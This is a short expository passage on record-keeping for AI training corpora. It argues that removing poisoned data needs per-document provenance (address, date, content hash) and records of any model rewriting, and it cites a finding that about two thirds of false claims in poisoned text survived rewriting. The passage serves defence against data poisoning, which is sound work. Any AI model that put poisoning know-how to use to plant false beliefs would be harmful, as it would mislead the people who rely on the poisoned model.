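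*Audit Trails for Accountability* proposes that developers record, at a minimum, the sources, collection method and licence of each part of a corpus, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the version used in training. These records would describe whole components of the corpus, but removing poison would require records for individual documents, including the address, the date and a hash of the content, since a page can change after collection. Developers would also need to record any rewriting. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, about two thirds of the false claims survived, and a record that began with the rewriting model would not show which website those claims came from.
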